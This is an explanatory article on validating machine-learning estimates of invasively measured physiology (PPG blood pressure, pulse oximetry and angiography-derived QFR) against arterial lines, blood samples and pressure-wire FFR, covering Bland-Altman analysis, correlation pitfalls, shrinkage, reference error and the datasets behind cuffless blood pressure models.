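# Validating machine-learning estimates of invasively measured physiology

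## What a catheter measures and what a model infers

Doctors take some measurements by putting a needle, a wire or a catheter (a thin flexible tube) into a blood vessel. They track blood pressure during major surgery through a catheter in an artery, check the oxygen level of arterial blood by drawing a sample, and measure how much a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow by passing a pressure-sensing wire through it. Engineers have long looked for ways to estimate the same quantities from signals that are easier to collect, such as light shone through a fingertip or X-ray images of the heart. Many recent methods use machine learning, in which a computer program learns the relation between signal and quantity from examples. Validation means testing whether such an estimate is good enough for a particular use. A less invasive estimate offered in place of an invasive measurement is called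 a proxy, and the invasive measurement researchers judge it against is called the reference measurement.

The three proxies considered here are at very different stages of adoption. The pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, became nearly universal in healthcare in the early 1990s, according to *Pulse Oximetry* (Moon, Daino and colleagues, 2026). Cardiologists already use software that computes the pressure loss in a coronary artery from X-ray images. Estimating blood pressure with a light sensor, the kind found in smartwatches, is still mostly a research subject.

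Models also estimate pressures inside the heart and lungs, such as the pulmonary artery pressure and the wedge pressure, an indirect measure of pressure on the left side of the heart. The survey that follows doesn't cover these estimates, and its results for the other three quantities are not evidence about them.

### Three reference measurements

An arterial line is a catheter that stays in an artery, most often the radial artery at the wrist, and records blood pressure continuously. Salt water fills the tubing between the artery and a sensor outside the body. Each pulse moves the water, which bends a diaphragm in the sensor, and a strain gauge turns the bending into an electrical signal that the monitor draws as a waveform (*Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring in Acute Heart Failure and Cardiogenic Shock*). *How to measure blood pressure using an arterial catheter* (Saugel, Kouz and colleagues,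 2020) describes the line as the clinical reference method in high-risk surgery and critical illness. Inflatable cuffs tend to read too high when pressure is low, and continuous recording through the line detects twice as much low blood pressure during surgery as intermittent cuff readings.

An arterial line can also be wrong. Staff have to set the sensor level with the vessel of interest, usually at the height of the heart, and a height error of 10 cm shifts the reading by 7.5 mmHg. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standards for cuff devices commonly allow an average error of about 5 mmHg, which is less than that shift. Readings also depend on the site, because the upper (systolic) pressure rises and the lower (diastolic) pressure falls slightly as the pulse travels from the aorta towards the wrist. A model trained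 on readings from radial lines therefore learns to estimate pressure in the radial artery, not the aorta.

For oxygen, the reference is a sample of arterial blood. A laboratory CO-oximeter, which distinguishes the different forms of haemoglobin, measures the arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2). This is the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, counting only the forms able to carry it. The pulse oximeter's estimate of the same quantity is called SpO2.

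Fractional flow reserve (FFR) takes more explaining. A cardiologist who sees a narrowing in a coronary artery wants to know how much blood flow it costs the heart muscle, and flow is hard to measure directly. Pressure is easier. The cardiologist passes a wire with a pressure sensor beyond the narrowing and gives a drug, usually adenosine, that opens the small vessels downstream. Their resistance is then low and steady, so flow is proportional to the pressure driving it. With Pd for the pressure beyond the narrowing, Pa for the pressure before it, Pv for the pressure in the veins and R for the resistance of the small vessels, the greatest flow with the narrowing is (Pd − Pv)/R and the greatest flow without it would be (Pa − Pv)/R. Dividing the first by the second removes R:

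FFR = (Pd − Pv) / (Pa − Pv)

In practice, cardiologists treat venous pressure as negligible and use FFR ≈ Pd/Pa. A value of 0.80 means that the narrowing reduces maximum flow by 20%, and 0.80 or below is the accepted threshold for considering treatment, usually a stent. Near that threshold, ignoring venous pressure can affect the treatment decision. If Pa is 100 mmHg, Pd is 82 and Pv is 10, the short formula gives 0.82 and the full one gives 0.80. *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* (Triantafyllis, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of more than 1,600 narrowings in which including venous pressure moved 9% from above 0.80 to 0.80 or below, although no value changed by more than 0.03.

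FFR is itself a pressure ratio used as a proxy for flow. *The new role of diagnostic angiography in coronary physiological assessment* recounts that cardiologists settled on its threshold after comparing FFR with non-invasive tests for poor blood supply to the heart muscle. In a pooled analysis that Triantafyllis and colleagues describe, the benefit of treatment was greatest at an FFR of 0.60 or below and declined to nothing at around 0.80. They therefore ask readers to treat comparisons with FFR as agreement between methods, and the same caution applies to any proxy for FFR.

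### Reasons to avoid the catheter

Most arterial lines cause no serious trouble. Saugel and colleagues put the risk of damage from interrupted blood supply below 0.1%, and permanent blockage of the radial artery is about as rare. Temporary blockage occurs in 1.5% to 35% of cases, and a line can also bring infection into the bloodstream. A randomised trial, *Deferring Arterial Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients with Shock* (2025), compared an early arterial line with an automated arm cuff in 1,010 patients with dangerously poor circulation. Bleeding or a haematoma from the catheter occurred in 8.2% of the arterial-line group and 1.0% of the cuff group. Within 28 days, 36.9% of the arterial-line group and 34.3% of the cuff group had died, which met the trial's requirement that deaths with the cuff strategy be no more than 5 percentage points higher. More patients in the cuff group reported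 pain or discomfort from their device (13.1% against 9.0%).

Many cardiologists do not use the pressure wire. Westra, Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Performance of In‐Procedure Angiography‐Derived Quantitative Flow Reserve*, reported that cardiologists in large areas of the world took such physiological measurements in fewer than 15% of eligible procedures. The wire adds to the cost and length of a procedure, and adenosine often causes chest pain and shortness of breath. But judging a narrowing by eye from X-ray images is unreliable. Among arteries that look 50% to 70% narrowed, FFR ranges from 0.3 to 1.0, and only about 35% of these arteries have an FFR of 0.80 or lower.

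Potail and colleagues cite World Health Organization estimates that 1.4 billion adults aged 30 to 79 had high blood pressure in 2024, and that close to half of them did not know it. A cuff measures their blood pressure at only a few moments in the day. An arterial line would measure it continuously, but doctors reserve lines for critically ill, anaesthetised or surgical patients. Arterial blood samples, like cuff readings, each describe a single moment.

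### How each proxy reaches its number

A proxy estimates a quantity from a related signal, but the relation always depends on other factors that the signal does not determine. The pulse oximeter compensates for this missing information with a calibration curve from healthy volunteers, the blood pressure model with patterns from past patients, and the coronary computation with assumptions about flow.

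The pulse oximeter sends red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Skin, bone and venous blood absorb a nearly constant amount, the steady or DC part of the signal. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger and adds a small pulsing part, AC. This recording of the pulse by light is photoplethysmography, or PPG. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more infrared, so the device computes

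R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

and a higher R means less oxygen. Physics alone does not supply the last step. The textbook law for light passing through a solution assumes a fixed path, while tissue scatters light, and Moon and colleagues note that applying the law directly gives saturations that are far too high. Manufacturers therefore fit a curve, SpO2 = a0 + a1R + a2R² + …, to healthy volunteers who breathe progressively less oxygen while researchers draw arterial blood. An R of 1 comes out at roughly 85%. Each manufacturer has its own curve and keeps it private, according to *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*.

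That fitting procedure is a small example of machine learning, and the same terms apply to larger models. The SaO2 from each blood sample is a label, the reference value attached to a recording. The recordings and labels used to set the constants a0, a1 and a2 are the training data. Checking whether the curve works requires test data that were not used to set the constants. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, recommends a test on at least 150 healthy volunteers, none of them from the group that produced the calibration curve.

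A calibration curve is also reliable only within the range of data used to fit it. Most commercial pulse oximeters are calibrated on volunteers with saturations between about 70% and 100%, and readings below 70% are unreliable. Some errors come from substances that the two colours of light cannot distinguish. Haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide produces a signal much like that of haemoglobin bound to oxygen, so a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning can have a normal reading while dangerously short of oxygen. Skin pigmentation is another source of error and has been studied extensively.

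Blood pressure from PPG starts from the same pulsing light signal but has a longer way to go, because the signal follows the volume of blood in the tissue and not its pressure. There is a physical connection between the two. For an artery modelled as an elastic tube, the speed of the pulse wave is

speed = √(E·h / (2·r·ρ))

where E is the stiffness of the wall, h its thickness, r the radius of the artery and ρ the density of blood. Arteries stiffen as pressure rises, so the wave travels faster and the pulse changes shape and timing. But age and disease also stiffen arteries. With everything else equal, a wall that is 20% stiffer carries the wave about 10% faster at the same blood pressure, and no formula for converting speed into pressure holds for everyone.

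Researchers therefore let a model learn the conversion. They take short stretches of PPG and label each with the pressure that an arterial line recorded at the same time. Some models receive features, meaning measurements such as the height, width and upstroke slope of the pulse. Others are neural networks, which take the raw waveform and learn their own features by adjusting many internal constants until their outputs come close to the labels. Both kinds learn which waveforms went with which pressures in the training data. The labels come from intensive care and the operating theatre because that is where arterial lines are used.

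The waveform can change while blood pressure stays the same, or change in a way that suggests pressure moved in the opposite direction. In *Peripheral Hemodynamics Estimation Using the Photoplethysmography Method*, a feature based on pulse width changed almost in proportion to wrist blood pressure as long as vessel resistance stayed constant. When cooling near the sensor made the vessels contract, the feature fell, although pressure in the arm rose in some cases. A model relying on that feature would have reported a drop in pressure. Stress and drugs also alter vessel tone, the degree to which the muscle in the vessel wall contracts. The fit of the device matters too. In *Mechanical Contact Conditions in Wearable Reflectance Photoplethysmography*, a lightly pressed wrist sensor often recorded a single-peaked or noisy pulse, moderate force brought out the usual two peaks, and greater force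 could distort the pulse back towards one.

Quantitative flow ratio (QFR) estimates FFR mostly from fluid mechanics. It needs two X-ray views of the coronary artery, at least 25 degrees apart, taken while contrast dye flows through it. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the vessel from these views, and an operator may correct the outline by hand. Counting the frames the dye takes to travel along the artery gives the speed of flow at rest. FFR is defined at maximal flow, but no drug is given to produce it, so the software converts the resting speed into a "virtual" maximal speed with a quadratic function, as *Angiographic Lesion Morphology Provides Incremental Value to Generalize Quantitative Flow Ratio* describes. It then divides the vessel into short segments, computes the pressure drop in each and adds them up. The drop follows a formula by the cardiologist Lance Gould, Δp = f·v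 + s·v², where v is the speed of flow, f represents friction along the narrowing and s represents the energy lost where the stream widens again beyond it.

The flow estimate is the weak point. *Angiography-Based Fractional Flow Reserve* (Scoccia, Tomaniak and colleagues, 2022) lists the simplifications, including steady flow and constant speed along the vessel. Maximal flow also depends on the heart muscle beyond the artery, which images of the artery do not show (Scoccia, Tomaniak and colleagues, 2022). An early study compared three ways of supplying the speed: one fixed value for all patients, a frame count at rest with its conversion, and a frame count during adenosine. These methods put the artery on the correct side of 0.80 in 80%, 86% and 87% of cases, respectively. The frame count at rest did nearly as well as the one during adenosine and became the standard version.

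QFR requires neither the wire nor adenosine, but the cardiologist still injects dye through a catheter. The American College of Cardiology's trial summary, *Functional Diagnostic Accuracy of Quantitative Flow Ratio in Online Assessment*, calls QFR "noninvasive", but only the step it adds to angiography is noninvasive. QFR also saves little time, taking a median of 5 minutes against 7 for FFR in the study by Westra and colleagues.

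### Four uses that need different evidence

Whether any of these estimates is good enough depends on how it is used. Screening tolerates the most error. If a watch sends people with suspiciously high readings for a cuff measurement, many false alarms are acceptable because the cuff will correct them. But the people the watch misses are not sent for a cuff measurement, so a validation study has to count missed cases in a population like the one that will wear the watch.

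An estimate that is always 10 mmHg too high can still show change, such as whether a new tablet is working. It can mislead if the relation between signal and pressure shifts during the same weeks. Many blood pressure models use personal calibration, which adjusts the model to one person using one or more reference readings from that person. Calibration removes a constant error but does not prevent later drift. It also makes good results easy to misread, because a device that repeated the last cuff reading would look accurate over an hour of stable pressure, even though it could not detect a change. A tracking study therefore has to include real changes in pressure.

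When a measurement guides treatment, its accuracy matters most near the treatment threshold. In the study by Westra and colleagues, the average difference between QFR and FFR was 0.01, but the two methods fell on the same side of the 0.80 threshold in only 71% of arteries with an FFR between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with 94% of those at 0.85 or above. About a third of the arteries lay close to the threshold. Comparing readings cannot show how much these disagreements harm patients, so cardiologists have run trials such as FAVOR III Europe, which randomly assigned 2,000 patients to decisions by QFR or by FFR with the same 0.80 cut-off and then counted deaths, heart attacks and unplanned procedures. A meta-analysis, *Angiography-derived versus wire-based fractional flow reserve for guiding coronary revascularization*, covers four such trials with 6,542 participants. Potail and colleagues graded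 six representative studies of light-based blood pressure estimation on a four-step scale, from a plausible physical link, through a model that works on one dataset and one that holds up in rigorous testing, to safe use in clinical decisions. None of the six reached the top step or provided evidence comparable to the QFR trials.

Full replacement is the most demanding use of an estimate, because the estimate has to be accurate in the sickest patients and there is no longer a reference for checking odd readings. Partial replacement is easier. Westra and colleagues derived a rule for treating arteries with a QFR of 0.77 or less, leaving those above 0.87 untreated, and using the wire for the rest. It would have avoided the wire in 64% of measurements and agreed with FFR 95% of the time. However, they chose the limits and tested them on the same patients, so the results would probably be somewhat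 worse in new patients.

Besides measuring pressure, an arterial line lets staff draw repeated blood samples without a new puncture each time, which a light sensor cannot do. In the trial that deferred the line in patients with shock, doctors could still insert one later if a patient met preset safety criteria, and 14.7% of the cuff group received an arterial catheter.

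## How agreement with the reference is measured

Screening, tracking, guiding treatment and replacing the catheter need different evidence, but studies of all four start with paired readings, one from the proxy and one from the reference measurement, taken from the same person at the same moment. Researchers then summarize hundreds or thousands of pairs in a few numbers, some of which can make a poor proxy look good.

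### Errors and limits of agreement

The error of one estimate is the estimate minus the reference reading. If a watch estimates 128 mmHg while the arterial line reads 120, the error is +8. For n pairs with errors e₁ to eₙ, researchers usually report three summaries:

mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

standard deviation (SD) = √( sum of (eᵢ − mean error)² / (n − 1) )

mean absolute error (MAE) = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

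The mean error, also called bias, shows whether the proxy reads high or low overall. Because positive and negative errors cancel, a proxy can have a mean error of zero and still be far off for every patient. The standard deviation (SD) of the errors measures how widely they scatter around their mean. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign.

The limits of agreement lie 1.96 SDs below and above the mean error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between these limits. A widely used standard for blood pressure devices allows a mean error of up to 5 mmHg and an SD of up to 8 mmHg. A proxy with both values at the maximum has limits of 5 − 1.96 × 8 = −10.7 mmHg and 5 + 1.96 × 8 = 20.7 mmHg. When the arterial line reads 120, an estimate from 109 to 141 would not be unusual, and about 30% of estimates would be more than 10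 mmHg off.

The same proxy has an MAE of 7.6 mmHg, which looks much better than its limits of agreement of −10.7 and 20.7 mmHg. Machine-learning papers tend to lead with the MAE, so it is useful to convert it to limits of agreement. If errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the MAE is 0.80 times the SD, and the limits are about ±2.5 times the MAE. Under these assumptions, an MAE of 12 mmHg corresponds to limits of roughly −30 and +30 mmHg.

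The limits of agreement are estimates from a sample. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed them as a standard analysis and gave an approximate standard error for each limit, √(3 × SD² / n). With an SD of 8 mmHg, each limit is uncertain by about ±6.5 mmHg for 20 patients and ±1.9 mmHg for 200. The formula assumes one pair of readings per person. A thousand short stretches of recording from 20 patients don't give the precision of a thousand patients, because errors in the same person tend to be similar.

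### Perfect correlation, wrong estimates

Many studies also report the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. r is 1 whenever the pairs fall exactly on a rising line, but the estimate agrees with the reference only if the two are equal at every point on that line. Bland and Altman gave the example of calipers that measure a double fold of skin. The double thickness correlates perfectly with the single thickness, although it is always twice as large.

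The same thing can happen with blood pressure. The table shows four invented proxies tested on four invented patients, whose arterial lines read 90, 110, 130 and 150 mmHg.

| What the proxy does | Its four estimates | Mean error | SD of errors | MAE | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 15 to the true pressure | 105, 125, 145, 165 | +15 | 0 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Pulls every pressure towards 120 | 108, 116, 124, 132 | 0 | 15.5 | 12 | 1.00 |
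| Scatters by 10 either way | 100, 100, 140, 140 | 0 | 11.5 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Always answers 120 | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 0 | 25.8 | 20 | undefined |

Of the three proxies for which r is defined, the one with the smallest MAE has the lowest correlation. The second proxy has a perfect correlation and zero mean error, yet it displays a worryingly low 90 as an ordinary 108. A perfect correlation is still useful because it means that the signal contains all the information needed. Someone who knew the rule could correct the display, but the doctor at the bedside sees the uncorrected 108.

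Correlation also depends on how widely the true values vary among participants. Suppose a proxy has random errors with an SD of 8 mmHg. Its correlation with the true pressure is 0.78 in a group whose true pressures have an SD of 10 mmHg, and 0.93 in a group with an SD of 20 mmHg, although the proxy is no better. Bland and Altman saw this in their own data on two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 across all 17 people, but 0.88 among those below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. A study that recruits people with very low and very high values is almost certain to find a high r.

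*Agreements between mean arterial pressure from radial and femoral artery measurements* (Wisanusattra and Khwannimit, 2022) compared hourly readings from arterial lines in the wrist and groin of 32 patients with severe shock. The readings correlated strongly (r = 0.89), but the wrist line read 7.6 mmHg lower on average. Doctors adjust drug doses to reach a target mean arterial pressure, so a difference of that size could change treatment.

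The concordance correlation coefficient is a better single measure of agreement than correlation because it reaches 1 only when every estimate equals its reference. For the first three proxies in the table it is 0.82, 0.69 and 0.89, with the scattering proxy highest. It still depends on the range of pressures in the sample, and older studies seldom report it. *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (2026) reports the MAE and SD, and uses r² instead of the concordance coefficient so that readers can compare its results with earlier work. Forty years earlier, Bland and Altman had named imitation as one reason for the popularity of correlation.

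### The Bland–Altman plot

Bland and Altman's alternative is a graph that plots the difference between the two methods against their average for each pair of measurements. Three horizontal lines mark the mean difference and the two limits of agreement. If the points are centred above or below zero, there is a constant offset, which the user can subtract. A wide vertical spread indicates scatter, which subtraction cannot remove. If the points slope up or down, the error depends on the size of the quantity.

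For the two breathing meters, the plot of differences showed disagreements of up to 80 litres per minute that were hard to see on the ordinary scatter plot. The limits of agreement were −80 and 76 litres per minute, too wide for clinical use despite the correlation of 0.94. Bland and Altman's example of good agreement was the pulse oximeter, then a new technique. It read 0.42 percentage points lower on average than an older saturation monitor, with limits from 2.8 points below to 2.0 points above, and they judged that it could replace the older monitor.

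Whether a difference of 2.8 points of saturation or 20 mmHg of pressure matters is a clinical question that can't be settled from the graph, and Bland and Altman advised researchers to decide it before collecting data. A common misreading skips this step and treats having most points within the 95% limits as evidence of good agreement. *Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation from Six Wearable Sensor Modalities in Multi-Motion-State Scenarios* (2025) lists this among its favourable results. But most points always lie within the limits, because the limits are calculated from the spread of the same points. Whatever the distribution of the errors, at least 74% must lie within 1.96 SDs of their mean. The paper's observation that the bias showed no clear trend from low to high pressure is much more informative.

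The horizontal axis shows the average of the two methods because every reference reading contains some random error. When the reference happens to read too high, the difference (estimate minus reference) comes out too low, so a plot of the difference against the reference slopes downwards even if both methods are equally good. Plotting the difference against the average removes this false slope when the two methods' random errors are similar in size.

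The differences between two methods sometimes spread out as the quantity grows. Bland and Altman found this when they compared two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens. They took logarithms before computing the limits of agreement, so that the limits could be expressed as ratios. One measurement was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other in about 95% of cases.

### Always guessing the average

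An error of 12 mmHg is hard to judge without knowing how large the error would be with no signal at all. The simplest baseline always predicts the average pressure of the training data. Its mean error is about zero if the test patients resemble the training patients, and the SD of its error equals the SD of blood pressure among the test patients.

Potail and colleagues describe a comparison by González and colleagues in which most models improved only modestly on this guess when tested on patients they had not been trained on, and some did worse. Researchers have begun to include this check. *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion* (2026), a smartwatch study, compares its model with two fixed estimates, the training average and the textbook 120/80 mmHg, to test whether the model has learned more than the population average.

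When a paper doesn't report the error from always guessing the mean, a reader can often estimate it from the SD of the reference values. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to estimate blood pressure from PPG. The best systolic MAE was 12.2 mmHg on new patients from the same dataset as the training data. Systolic pressure in that dataset had a mean of 115.5 mmHg and an SD of 18.9. If it is normally distributed, always guessing 115.5 gives an MAE of 0.80 × 18.9, or about 15.1 mmHg. The best network, trained on hundreds of thousands of recordings, therefore has an error only about 3 mmHg lower than a fixed guess.

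The model explains about 35% of the variance in blood pressure. Its MAE of 12.2 mmHg corresponds to errors with an SD of about 15.3 mmHg, while the readings themselves have an SD of 18.9 mmHg. Variance is the square of the SD, so the variance of the errors is (15.3 / 18.9)², or about 65%, of the variance in the readings. These figures are approximate because the SD of 18.9 describes the whole dataset, not only the test patients.

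A model that explains 35% of the variance has to be cautious. Training rewards a small average error, and when the signal is ambiguous the safest answer lies near the middle. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the mean. For a model that makes the best use of its signal, the average estimate for patients with true pressure y is

average estimate = mean + (share of variance explained) × (y − mean)

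The following example uses that formula and the figures above, but Moulaeifard and colleagues did not report it. A patient whose systolic pressure is 160 would get an estimate of 115.5 + 0.35 × (160 − 115.5), or about 131 on average. A patient at 80, who would need urgent treatment in intensive care, would get about 103. Estimates for patients at 160 would have an SD of about 9, so only about 16% of them would reach 140, a common threshold for high blood pressure, and a watch using such a model to screen for hypertension would miss about five of every six people at 160.

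Stretching the estimates away from the middle could make the estimates for patients at 160 mmHg average 160, but it would also magnify the noise. The SD of the errors would rise from 15 to about 26 mmHg, worse than the 18.9 mmHg from the fixed guess. Correcting the averages without increasing the errors requires better information about the patient, such as a stronger signal or a recent cuff reading.

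Shrinkage does not show up in the mean error, because overestimates at low pressure cancel underestimates at high pressure. It appears in a Bland–Altman plot as a downward tilt. In the illustration, the points fall by about 6 mmHg for every 10 mmHg of average pressure, and the fixed guess produces a straight line with a slope of −2. A study can also report errors separately for patients with low, normal and high pressure, which is easier to read than a tilted plot.

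### When the reference is wrong

So far the reference has counted as the truth. But every arterial line and pressure wire has errors of its own, and the differences between proxy and reference contain both sets. If the errors are independent of each other, their variances add:

SD² of the differences = SD² of the proxy's errors + SD² of the reference's errors

If the differences between the proxy and the reference have an SD of 8 mmHg and the reference's errors have an SD of 5 mmHg, the proxy's own errors have an SD of √(64 − 25), or about 6.2 mmHg. Omitting this correction attributes the catheter's errors to the proxy.

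Repeated readings are needed to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the reference's own random error. Bland and Altman took two readings with each of two breathing meters in every person. The differences between repeats had an SD of 21.6 litres per minute for the large meter and 28.2 for the small one. The difference between two readings has twice the random error variance of a single reading, so the error variances of the two meters add up to about 630. The variance of the differences between meters was about 1,500. Random error therefore explained about 40% of the disagreement, and the rest came from the meters responding differently to particular people.

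For arterial lines, the closest equivalent is two lines in one patient. *Arterial site selection for measurement of mean arterial pressure in septic shock* (Bhaskar, Gurjar and colleagues, 2022) compared lines at the groin and the wrist in 80 patients with shock caused by infection, averaging three simultaneous readings. The difference in systolic pressure had an SD of 8.1 mmHg, with limits of agreement from −13.3 to 19.1 mmHg. For mean pressure, the average over the whole heartbeat, the SD was 2.9 mmHg. A perfect estimate of systolic pressure at the groin would therefore have failed a test that allowed an SD of at most 8 mmHg against the wrist line. Part of the 8.1 mmHg comes from real differences between the two arteries rather than measurement error. These patients were also on a drug that tightens blood vessels, so the SD may be smaller in healthier people.

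The pressure difference between arteries also varies from patient to patient. Jozwiak, Al Kahf and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison between invasive radial and femoral arterial pressures and carotid tonometry*, measured the pulse at the neck with an external sensor in 98 intensive care patients who already had an arterial line. Systolic pressure was on average 12 mmHg higher at the wrist than at the neck, with an SD of 11. Subtracting 12 from each wrist reading would correct the average but leave the estimate wrong for most patients.

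The tubing of an arterial line can also distort the reference pressure. The salt water in it has a natural frequency, at which it oscillates most readily, of typically 12 to 25 cycles per second (Lam, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Intraoperative Invasive Blood Pressure Monitoring and the Potential Pitfalls*). The pulse contains components of up to 20 to 25 cycles per second, so it can make the water oscillate, which raises the recorded peak above the real one. Engineers call such a line underdamped. Air bubbles, clots and kinks flatten the peak instead. Neither problem changes the mean pressure much, and Lam and colleagues recommend treating patients by the mean when the waveform looks suspect.

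Underdamping is common in arterial lines. Romagnoli, Ricci and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of invasive arterial pressure monitoring in cardiovascular patients*, tested the lines of 300 patients by flushing them with fluid at high pressure and recording how the fluid oscillated afterwards. In 92 patients (30.7%) the line was underdamped, and its systolic reading averaged 28.5 mmHg above that of an arm cuff, compared with 4.1 mmHg in the other patients. Cuff readings are imperfect, but their errors are unlikely to explain a gap seven times as large.

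These errors also weaken the assumption that the proxy's errors are independent of the reference's. Romagnoli and colleagues found underdamped lines more often in patients with a history of high blood pressure or with disease in several arteries, and these conditions also alter the pulse that a light sensor records. A model trained on these labels could learn to reproduce the overshoot, and its estimates would then match the faulty line rather than the patient's true pressure. If a proxy's errors have an SD of 8 mmHg, the reference's have an SD of 5 mmHg, and the two are correlated at 0.5, the differences have an SD of only 7 mmHg, which makes the proxy look more accurate than it is.

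Reference error can't account for most of the variance in systolic pressure that the PPG model above leaves unexplained. That share is 65%, and even a reference error with an SD of 8 mmHg would make up only about 18% of the variance.

Fractional flow reserve (FFR), measured with a coronary pressure wire, is more repeatable. *Repeatability of Fractional Flow Reserve Despite Variations in Systemic and Coronary Hemodynamics* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) analysed FFR from 190 patients, each measured twice with a two-minute rest in between. The differences between the paired readings had a mean of −0.001 and an SD of 0.018, which implies an error SD of about 0.013 for a single reading. This result required a strict rule for when to read the pressure ratio, because the ratio often fluctuates during the drug infusion. The study used the lowest average over five consecutive good-quality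 heartbeats. Reading the ratio at a fixed one minute gave values that differed from these by 0.065 on average.

Repeat readings taken minutes apart cannot reveal an error that both share. The wire's sensor can drift during a procedure, and *Quantification of the Effect of Pressure Wire Drift on the Diagnostic Performance* (Cook, Ahmad and colleagues, 2016) notes that a drift of 2 mmHg can be enough to change how a narrowing is classified. If the pressure is 100 mmHg before the narrowing and 80 beyond it, such a drift turns an FFR of 0.80 into 0.78 or 0.82. *How Do PET Myocardial Blood Flow Reserve and FFR Differ?* reports that no one has measured how FFR varies over weeks, because doctors are reluctant to repeat the procedure in stable patients.

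### Errors near a cut-off

When a measurement leads to a yes-or-no decision, an error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. For example, an artery with a true fractional flow reserve (FFR) of 0.78 is just inside the range for considering a stent, which ends at 0.80. If a proxy has no bias and its errors are normally distributed with an SD of 0.05, 34% of its estimates for this artery will be above the threshold. That share falls to 16% at a true FFR of 0.75 and 2% at 0.70. At exactly 0.80, half the estimates will be above the threshold, however precise the proxy is.

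Overall agreement therefore depends heavily on which arteries a study includes. This proxy would be right 66% of the time if every artery had a true FFR of 0.78 or 0.82, and 98% of the time if every artery had a true FFR of 0.70 or 0.90. Two studies of the same software can report very different accuracy without either being wrong, so a percentage agreement means little without the distribution of true FFR values.

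Repeated FFR measurements can also fall on different sides of the cutoff. Petraco, Sen and colleagues used an older set of FFR measurements, repeated ten minutes apart, to calculate how often a second reading would lead to the same decision as the first. The decision would be the same more than 95% of the time when the first reading was outside the range from 0.75 to 0.85, less than 80% of the time when it was between 0.77 and 0.83, and about 50% of the time when it was close to 0.80. The repeated measurements that Johnson and colleagues analysed varied less. With their SD of 0.018, repeating a reading of 0.77 would lead to the same decision about 95% of the time.

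QFR should therefore be compared with a repeated FFR measurement, which would not agree perfectly with the first either. Westra and colleagues found that QFR and FFR agreed in 71% of arteries with an FFR between 0.75 and 0.84. If the readings are spread evenly over that range, the SD of 0.018 implies that two FFR measurements would agree in about 84% of arteries, or closer to three-quarters based on the older data. QFR still does worse than a repeated FFR, but the gap is much smaller than the 29 percentage points that separate QFR from perfect agreement.

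Computed estimates also have to be repeatable, and the operator's choices can change them. In *Operator-dependent variability of angiography-derived fractional flow reserve and the implications for treatment*, an expert processed 50 cases twice with software similar in purpose to QFR, and in five cases (10%) the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

Some misclassifications do more harm than others. The benefit of a stent shrinks as FFR approaches 0.80, so a patient at 0.78 who goes untreated because of a proxy's estimate probably loses little, while a patient at 0.60 could lose a lot. A count of disagreements weights both errors equally. Reporting how far the reference value was from the threshold in each misclassified case would distinguish them.

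## Learning from few catheter labels

Moulaeifard and colleagues trained their blood pressure networks on 416,880 ten-second stretches of PPG from just 1,158 people. Few people can supply labels, because each label requires an arterial line. The best network's error was only about 3 mmHg smaller than that of a fixed guess.

The scarcity of labels affects the other two proxies, pulse oximetry and QFR, less. Healthy volunteers supply the labels for pulse oximeters. Pressure-wire labels come only from patients whose doctors are already examining a coronary artery, but QFR needs few labels because it relies mostly on fluid mechanics. A blood pressure model has to learn nearly the whole relation between its inputs and blood pressure from labeled examples.

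### Two hospitals

Much of the research relies on recordings from a single hospital in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the clinical records of the hospital's intensive care patients. According to the *MIMIC-III Waveform Database* on PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, the accompanying signals come from bedside monitors in some of the intensive care units, and the staff's choices determined which signals each recording contains. PhysioNet could link 22,317 of the waveform records to 10,282 identified patients, and these records make up the *MIMIC-III Waveform Database Matched Subset*. The review *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* found that 31 studies used MIMIC-III or its predecessors, more than any other source.

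The other main source is VitalDB, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) describe in *VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients*. It covers 6,388 non-cardiac operations, 95% of them under general anaesthesia, in 10 of the 31 operating rooms of a hospital in Seoul. Lee and colleagues warn that data from one hospital and one ethnic group can lead to overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

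Many surgical patients have no label either. In *Causal Effect and Personalization of Intraoperative Hypotension Burden*, a study of kidney injury after surgery that uses VitalDB, 2,578 of 5,989 adult operations under general anaesthesia (43%) had no annotated arterial line. Anaesthetists tend to use arterial lines for riskier patients and longer operations, so labelled patients are not a random sample even of surgical patients.

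Wang, Mohseni and colleagues (2023) combined the two sources into *PulseDB*, the largest cleaned dataset of its kind at the time. They kept the 4,941 records from Boston and 3,458 from Seoul that contained PPG, an electrocardiogram (ECG, the heart's electrical signal) and arterial pressure together. They then cut the recordings into ten-second segments, discarded the poor ones and labelled each of the remaining 5,245,454 segments, which came from 5,361 people, with its average systolic and diastolic pressure.

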